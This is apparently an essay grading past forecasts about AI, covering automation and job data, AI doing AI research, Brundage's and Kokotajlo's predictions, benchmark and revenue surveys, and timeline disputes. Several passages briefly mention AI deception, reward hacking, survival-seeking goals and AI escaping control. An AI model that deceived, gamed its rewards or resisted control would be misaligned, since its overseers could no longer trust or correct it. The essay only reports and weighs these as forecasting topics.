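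An opinion article in IndustryWeek reports similar results up to the end of 2021. Jobs for insurance underwriters grew by 16.4%, though Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 99% risk of automation. Jobs for recreational therapists, which they had rated the safest from automation, shrank by 8.9%. The correlation between risk scores and job losses was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job losses.

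Broady and colleagues extended the comparison to 2024 in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They could match only 70 occupations, 36 of them high-risk. Employment in the high-risk group fell by 3% on average, with falls of 51% for telemarketers, 47% for switchboard operators and 33% for proofreaders.

That average gives every occupation equal weight, so fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, raise it a lot. Without them, the average fall is about 6%. Splitting the list by a second score is more useful. Microsoft researchers based this score on what people successfully did with the company's Copilot chatbot. In the 15 high-risk occupations that suit a chatbot, such as telephone operators, the median change was a 7% fall. In the 21 that don't, such as paving and roofing, it was a 2% fall. Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs therefore did worse where the work mostly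 involved language, though telemarketing and switchboard jobs had been declining long before ChatGPT.

Broady and colleagues also compared the occupations most and least suited to AI, regardless of their old risk scores. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by 4% in the most suited occupations and fell by about 1% in the least suited. They suggest that AI was helping workers more than replacing them. Average wages in the most suited occupations rose by 21.7%, but US consumer prices rose by about 23%, so real pay fell slightly. Wages in the least suited occupations rose by 25%.

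### Young workers

Totals like these can hide what happens to people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Between late 2022 and July 2025, pay hardly changed, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6–9%. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly 20%.

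Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after a boom. To account for this, the three economists compared workers within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs still did 13% worse than those in the least exposed ones. The result also held when they left out technology firms. Companies may have cut junior office jobs for another reason, such as having hired too many juniors in 2021, but the timing and the pattern across occupations make AI a likely part of the explanation.

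Two careful studies from 2025 found that AI had almost no effect on the labor market. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their hours and earnings. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and the records ruled out an average effect on hours or earnings of more than 1%. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American occupations had shifted only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before the release.

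These findings can all be true at once. If workers under 26 hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation and a tenth of those jobs disappear, total employment there falls by less than 1%, which would be hard to detect in a national survey. Denmark's employers may also have behaved differently from American ones. On balance, the evidence favours a small effect up to mid-2025, concentrated on beginners. It doesn't settle whether the effect has changed since then, as AI agents have become much more capable.

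No forecast from 2013–2018 described this pattern. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single score, and Arntz and colleagues, who looked at individual workers, expected the less qualified to be harmed most. But the young developers in the payroll data mostly have degrees, and they are losing out because AI is good at the simple, well-specified tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

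### The researchers' own job

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected their own occupation to be automated last, in at least 80 years. Frey and Osborne similarly gave computer and information research scientists a 1.5% chance of being automated.

Self-flattery may have played a part. But people also know the fiddly parts of their own job far better than those of other jobs, so a surgeon or a shop assistant might have made the same mistake in the other direction.

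AI now does a good deal of AI research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a score to improve for each fault, which made the task much easier than deciding what to study.

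Choosing what to study still seems hard for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how this affects the pace of research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

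That is believable because writing code is only part of a project. If it takes 30% of the time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project still takes 73% of the original time (0.7 + 0.03). Researchers would finish about 1.4 times as fast, or less if they had to spend longer checking the code or waiting for computers to run experiments.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing a change that came after October. AI could also contribute more and more while progress stays on trend, if each gain takes more work than the last. The October account deserves more weight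 for now because it included measurements, and because an executive has good reason to sound optimistic about his own company's products.

Neither account describes a machine that can do an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply than a person, so the survey's date hasn't been proved wrong. The order it predicted looks much less likely to hold. A laboratory can already give an agent a well-defined research problem and get back a useful result, but no hospital can leave a robot to operate on a patient unsupervised. Respondents put AI research last, at least 30 years after surgery, so their order will be wrong if machines master AI research first.

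## Which kinds of reasoning held up

Frey and Osborne used the same method to estimate every occupation's chance of automation. Their estimate of 0.4% for doctors still looks sensible, but their 3.8% for writers looks too low. A grader who checked only the estimate for doctors would greatly overrate the method.

To judge a way of reasoning, a grader should record it as the forecaster gave it at the time, check that it led to the forecast, check whether the event happened for that reason, and look for cases where the same reasoning failed. People often pick a date by instinct and find an argument for it afterwards, so a good argument published with a correct date may not be how the forecaster reached that date.

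Few forecasters left enough on record for such a check. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use, did.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Brundage published 13 forecasts with probabilities, nearly all for the end of that year, and gave reasons for many of them. He graded himself a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). The table lists the 11 that count towards his score. Game scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a professional tester's score is 100%.

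| Forecast | Main basis | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | Trend | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | Trend | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | Trend | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Atari programs that need far less data | Recent results | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Over 120% in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes | Recent results | 60% | True | 0.16 |
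| Over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | Optimistic experts | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | An optimistic expert | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Something "really impressive" in transfer learning | A fashionable topic | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | Early results | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Nobody beats AlphaGo | Its record | 90% | True | 0.01 |
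| No human-level AI | Common knowledge | 95% | True | 0.00 |

Brundage's eleven forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. He reported 0.22 because his sum included a forecast he had meant to leave out. The three ranges he got by extending lines on a graph average 0.12. The other eight average about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

The Atari scores rose partly because researchers used more computing power and game experience, a reason he hadn't given. A program called Ape-X reached a median of 434%, but it used far more of both than earlier programs. The best program with resources like those of 2016 reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the grading, thought that all three ranges would have been wrong on equal computing power. A forecaster who credited the rise to better ideas alone would have misunderstood it. Ape-X also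 settled two of the forecasts at once, so the three successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that moves at random almost never gets that far, just as one that clicks at random would almost never book a train ticket. Brundage's graph couldn't reveal this problem because it showed the median, or middle, score across 57 games, which can keep rising while programs score nothing in the hardest ones. He later wrote that he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts. He said he met many such people because the expectation of rapid progress leads some people to worry about AI. OpenAI reached the required score in October 2018, ten months late.

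He also gave even odds that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, through some mixture of deep reinforcement learning, more hardware and more researchers. DeepMind used that mixture to beat a professional in December 2018 but didn't announce the win until January 2019, so graders could disagree about how to score even this precise forecast.

Brundage's explanation of why his speech recognition forecast missed was better than the forecast itself. He suggested that accuracy might improve predictably with more data, as Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had just reported, and that it might take a few hundred thousand hours of recordings to find out. The largest collections then held around 20,000 hours. In 2022, Whisper's 680,000 hours were enough. Brundage gave no date, but reasoning from the curve relating data to accuracy got him much closer than trusting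 an expert had.

Measured trends seem reliable for a year or two, provided the question is about the measured quantity itself. They are less reliable over longer periods, as Bostrom's predicted date for Go showed.

### Many experts and one favourite method

The 2016 survey of hundreds of experts did well at predicting how many milestones AI would reach in ten years, but not which ones. Asking that many people therefore only partly prevented the mistake that Brundage made with a few. Averaging cancels out one person's enthusiasm, but not a belief that most of the field shares.

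In the month the survey began, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that survey answers were mostly off the cuff. He also thought that if a few approaches proved very general, an average would miss it, because it counts the people working on those approaches the same as everyone else. That describes what happened with language models well. Only a handful of respondents in 2016 can have known much about pretraining on text, and the survey gave their views no extra weight.

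Forecasters can instead assume that the most successful current method will keep succeeding. In 2016 that method was reinforcement learning on games, and it did keep improving at the kind of task where it had already succeeded. The assumption worked for StarCraft but failed when OpenAI expected practice on games and websites to lead to language. LeCun did better by asking how much a machine could learn from each example, which concerns a method's limits more than its record.

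### Moravec's paradox and the one-second rule

Many people guess what machines will do next from what people find hard. Two well-known rules of this kind give nearly opposite advice.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now use "Moravec's paradox" for the broader claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu, offered business leaders a different rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). If a typical person could do a mental task with "less than one second of thought", AI could probably automate it then or soon. Fortune (2017) reported him repeating it two months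 later.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that people constantly repeat the paradox but have never tested it. If it were true, he writes, AI would automate scientific research before folding clothes. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), he sees the paradox as more a statement of technologists' values than of fact.

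The 2016 survey's list of 32 milestones allows a rough test, since nobody chose them to illustrate either rule. For 16 of them, the standard is an expert, a champion or a successful artist, and for nine it is an ordinary person, such as a novice player, a shop employee or an amateur translator. The other seven fall in between or have no clear human standard. AI has clearly reached six of the 16 expert milestones (38%) and three of the nine ordinary ones (33%). Including disputed milestones raises the shares to 75% and 56%. Someone else might sort a few milestones differently, but how hard a task is for people was clearly a poor guide, in either direction, to whether AI has mastered it.

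Moravec's own claim was narrower, covering perception and mobility, and parts of it no longer hold. By 2018 programs were better than people at labelling standard test images, and robots now outrun the best athletes. His claim still fits manual tasks such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO. People who relied on it would have forecast those tasks better than the 2016 respondents, who expected AI to fold laundry decades before it mastered the Putnam mathematics contest.

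The supply of data explains better than evolution why machines learned to recognise objects before they could handle them skilfully. The web holds billions of captioned pictures but almost no records of what fingers feel. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* sets out the usual evolutionary explanation, which is that natural selection has had time to make people extremely good at very old skills that matter greatly for survival, so engineers have a lot to match. That may be true of hands, but eyes are at least as old, and object recognition still came fairly early.

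Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has some evidence that a pretrained robot model can learn difficult household tasks from little data. It adapted a model to a set of these tasks, collecting under nine hours of data for most of them, and the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. That success rate is still too low for household use.

Ng's rule did well on the tasks he had in mind. The rest of *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* discusses supervised learning, with examples such as tagging photographs and recognising speech. Both are quick judgements that AI now handles well. But the rule fails in rare situations. A driver can see in less than a second that a load sticking out of a delivery truck blocks the road, but the Waymo outside Brooks's house still failed to recognise this after three attempts.

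Ng's rule didn't exclude longer tasks, but anyone who took one second as a boundary would have put the six-hour Putnam contest near the end of the list. They would have missed that a machine can string many short steps together. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo compared one pass through a language model to a snap judgement, and described systems that link many passes by saving notes for later ones. Ng's rule is a fair guide to what a machine can do in a single step, but not to how much it will achieve with thousands of steps in a row.

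A more recent test suggests that neither Moravec nor Ng considered tasks that take weeks of chasing replies and correcting mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance of organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. AI solved the problem in July. By mid-August she couldn't tell whether any AI had organised a party, and she was sure that none had organised a wedding. Planning a party takes this kind of sustained work, but no brilliance, very little perception and no manual skill. Cotra concedes that an AI might manage it today if someone were willing to pay for the set-up.

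### Costs and incentives

Brundage and colleagues foresaw tailored phishing by asking which attacks AI would make cheaper, but they did not foresee when it would arrive. Lower costs matter only once the software is good enough, and forecasters can't tell from this reasoning when that will be. The reasoning can also fail when the thing that becomes cheaper was never very useful, as with personalised political messages.

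Arguments from goals worked best when the forecaster could identify the actual score that training increases, as with reward hacking. Bostrom based his claims about patience and survival on goals an imagined machine might have, and the behaviors he predicted have been seen only partly or not at all.

People's incentives are even harder to reason from, because people usually have several at once. Late in 2024, forecasters predicted the best AI score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises. According to Epoch AI, many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would make their models look dangerous. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. A company may also want to publish a high score to attract customers or to be seen warning the public.

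### What Matthews got wrong in 2015

In summer 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to find the most useful ways to do good. He had expected to hear about malaria nets and farm animals, but most people wanted to talk about AI. The main panel included Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract effective altruists from people they could help.

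Eleven years later, Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He blames two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream institutions would be responding, with computer scientists issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers preparing for a shock. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and needed many leaps of imagination. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them.

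Institutions' silence about AI was very weak evidence that it would not upend society soon. Suppose someone in 2015 gave AI a 10% chance of doing so within fifteen years. If banks and insurers would have stayed silent 95% of the time when such a change was coming and 99% of the time when it wasn't, their silence should have lowered the estimate only to about 9.6%. Institutions tend to prepare for things that have happened before or that someone makes them prepare for. Matthews now thinks they were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

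He relied on visible prototypes to judge which technology would come first, and this misled him. A prototype shows that something is possible but gives little indication of how long the remaining work will take. Prototype self-driving cars were on the road in 2015, when no chatbot could hold a conversation, yet chatbots reached most people first.

Both habits sometimes give the right answer. Hospitals kept training radiologists after 2016 despite Hinton's advice to stop, and they were right. Matthews himself cites the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists, as a case where speculation went badly wrong. Anyone who had waited for mainstream institutions to endorse the group's ideas would have avoided many errors.

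Matthews's account of his own mistakes is more useful than the new rule he has adopted, which is to trust the people who took AI seriously early. He names three he met in 2015 who went on to do influential work, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. He remembers them partly because they succeeded, and their careers show that AI became important, which is a much weaker claim than that it will escape control. Matthews also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which has funded AI safety work for a decade.

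### The seven kinds side by side

| Reasoning | Hit | Miss | Date | Order | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | Atari scores in 2017 | Bostrom's date for Go | Good for a year or two | Useful only where both things have curves | No help |
| Pooling expert opinion | Number of milestones by 2026 | Putnam contest, 24 years too late | Good for totals, poor for single events | Two-thirds of pairs right | Rarely asked |
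| Assuming the leading method will continue | StarCraft | Games as the route to language | Fair in the method's own field | Poor | Wrong in 2016 |
| Ranking tasks by human difficulty | Laundry after mathematics | Picture recognition, for Moravec | None given | Close to chance | No help |
| Asking what becomes cheaper | AI-written phishing | Messages for swing voters | Two or three years too early | Poor | Right about cheap labour, not about chatbots |
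| Arguing from goals and incentives | Reward hacking | Hidden hacking scores | None given | Weak | Good on the fault, poor on the machine |
| Trusting established institutions | Radiologists still needed | AI dismissed in 2015 | Too late for big changes | Poor | No help |

Only reasoning based on numbers produced usable dates, and it revealed almost nothing about what sort of machine would come. The arguments about costs and goals described events well but couldn't date them. A forecaster in 2016 who wanted to predict both an event and its date would have had to combine the two approaches, for example by using the cost argument to predict the type of crime and a trend in text quality to predict the year.

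### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Kokotajlo did something like this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a plausible history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023 and continued year by year to 2026. He based the growth of models on existing trends and asked at each stage what people would obviously try next.

*What 2026 Looks Like* described chatbots that were fun but shallow, then a wave of hype, then a shift from bigger models to models that run for longer before they answer. Its 2026 has AI assistants that finally work and hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its claims about 2022–2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong, though the printed totals leave out two claims. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and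 44% for 2024, as expected in a story where each year builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some claims were as vague as "the hype is building".

His errors closely follow the older pattern. His technical claims, which relied on trends and on language models continuing to improve, did better than his social ones. He thought cheap AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and he accepts in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that he was probably wrong. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they were late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds two events that came earlier than he predicted. AI matched people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022 rather than 2025, and the US limited chip exports to China in 2022,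 about two years before he expected.

The forecast of useful agents best shows why it helps to check a forecast's reasons as well as its result. Kokotajlo was right about the date and most of the form, but wrong about the training. He expected developers to combine language models with game-playing programs and train them on games such as Diplomacy. Agents arrived in 2025, and developers did train language models by reinforcement learning, but on mathematics, programming and web research. He made the same mistake about games as OpenAI did in 2016, though a much smaller one, because his agents could already read.

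He told Collier that he had been lucky with the exact years. If 100 people each wrote such a story and each had a 1% chance of matching events this well, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But hardly anyone else wrote one in such detail, which makes luck a weaker explanation. He has since taken a fairer test, a forecasting survey for 2025 with fixed questions, and came 41st of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. His own organisation helped run the survey, but the benchmark scores that decided much of it were public.

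His next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the forecast pace. The scenario also got the order of developments wrong. *AI 2027 Tracker* notes that an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario had an AI do so, although general ability was behind the scenario's schedule.

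### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

That 2025 survey drew 421 people, some of whom answered only part of it. The table shows the median forecasts that Epoch AI reports.

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
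| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were good for a year of very fast change. They were a little easier to make than they look, because OpenAI published results for its o3 model while the survey was open. Those results raised the starting point to 24% in mathematics and 72% in programming.

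Revenue also had a trend, but extending it produced forecasts that were too low. The starting figure was months old, and the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because growth sped up to nearly five times in a year. Many respondents had assumed two or three times a year because that was what they had seen before.

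Benchmarks have a maximum score, and laboratories work directly on improving their results, so scores rise fairly steadily. Revenue depends on what customers find useful, and concern about AI depends on what else people have to worry about. The respondents had good measurements of the technology but poor ones of customers and the public. They underestimated revenue and overestimated concern, so they weren't simply pessimists or enthusiasts about AI's effects.

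Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected it later predicted benchmark results about equally well, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little reason to trust anyone's date for when machines will outperform people at everything.

### The same few people

All of this rests on perhaps two dozen forecasts, and the forecasters kept talking to one another, so their successes are not independent evidence. Karnofsky based his views in 2016 mainly on long conversations with three friends, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned that they were not a representative sample. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the misuse report, and Olah is among those who impressed Matthews. Kokotajlo started from Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy and changed its numbers. Cotra came third in the 2025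 survey, and Matthews gives her accuracy as a reason to trust the whole group.

The choice of questions also favours AI. Cotra notes that she picked her tasks for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for machines. The same must be true of many milestones from 2016.

Vague forecasts cause bitter disputes because each side can remember them differently. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) alleged that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy believed human-level AI was at least 30 years away and the chance of AI ruining everything was at most 10%. He said these beliefs determined its funding. He cited Cotra's report, whose median forecast was about 2050, and asked insiders to prove him wrong. His own institute had depended partly on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it.

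One researcher who had known the organisation well agreed that those two numbers fairly described it around 2020. Karnofsky replied that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thinks it is more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. So Yudkowsky is largely right about the beliefs.

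Yudkowsky's argument about the grants is weaker. Karnofsky had written in May 2016 that the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason for making AI such a high priority. Others in the discussion said that staff deliberately funded work for the case where AI came early, because they thought it was the case they could most affect. A grantmaker can think early AI is unlikely and still spend most of its budget preparing for it. Yudkowsky answered that calm talk of small probabilities does harm on a sinking ship. Grant records can't settle that complaint, because it is about tone and influence.

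His own forecasts are harder to grade than the ones he attacks. In 2017 he and Bryan Caplan bet at even odds on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and in December 2022 he joked about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. He says his real answer to Cotra was that nobody knew, and that if pressed he would call her dates too late. That position was defensible, but a grader can't give it as much credit as a numerical forecast that could have turned out wrong.

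A group of superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, greatly underestimated the cost of training AI. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, but companies had passed $100 million by 2023. Cotra's report, from the organisation that Yudkowsky accuses of complacency, had made a much higher forecast of a billion dollars by 2025.

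The argument about timelines can't be settled yet. Karnofsky's definition roughly requires AI to do most jobs unaided or replace scientists entirely. AI still can't do either, and his 20-year period runs until May 2036.
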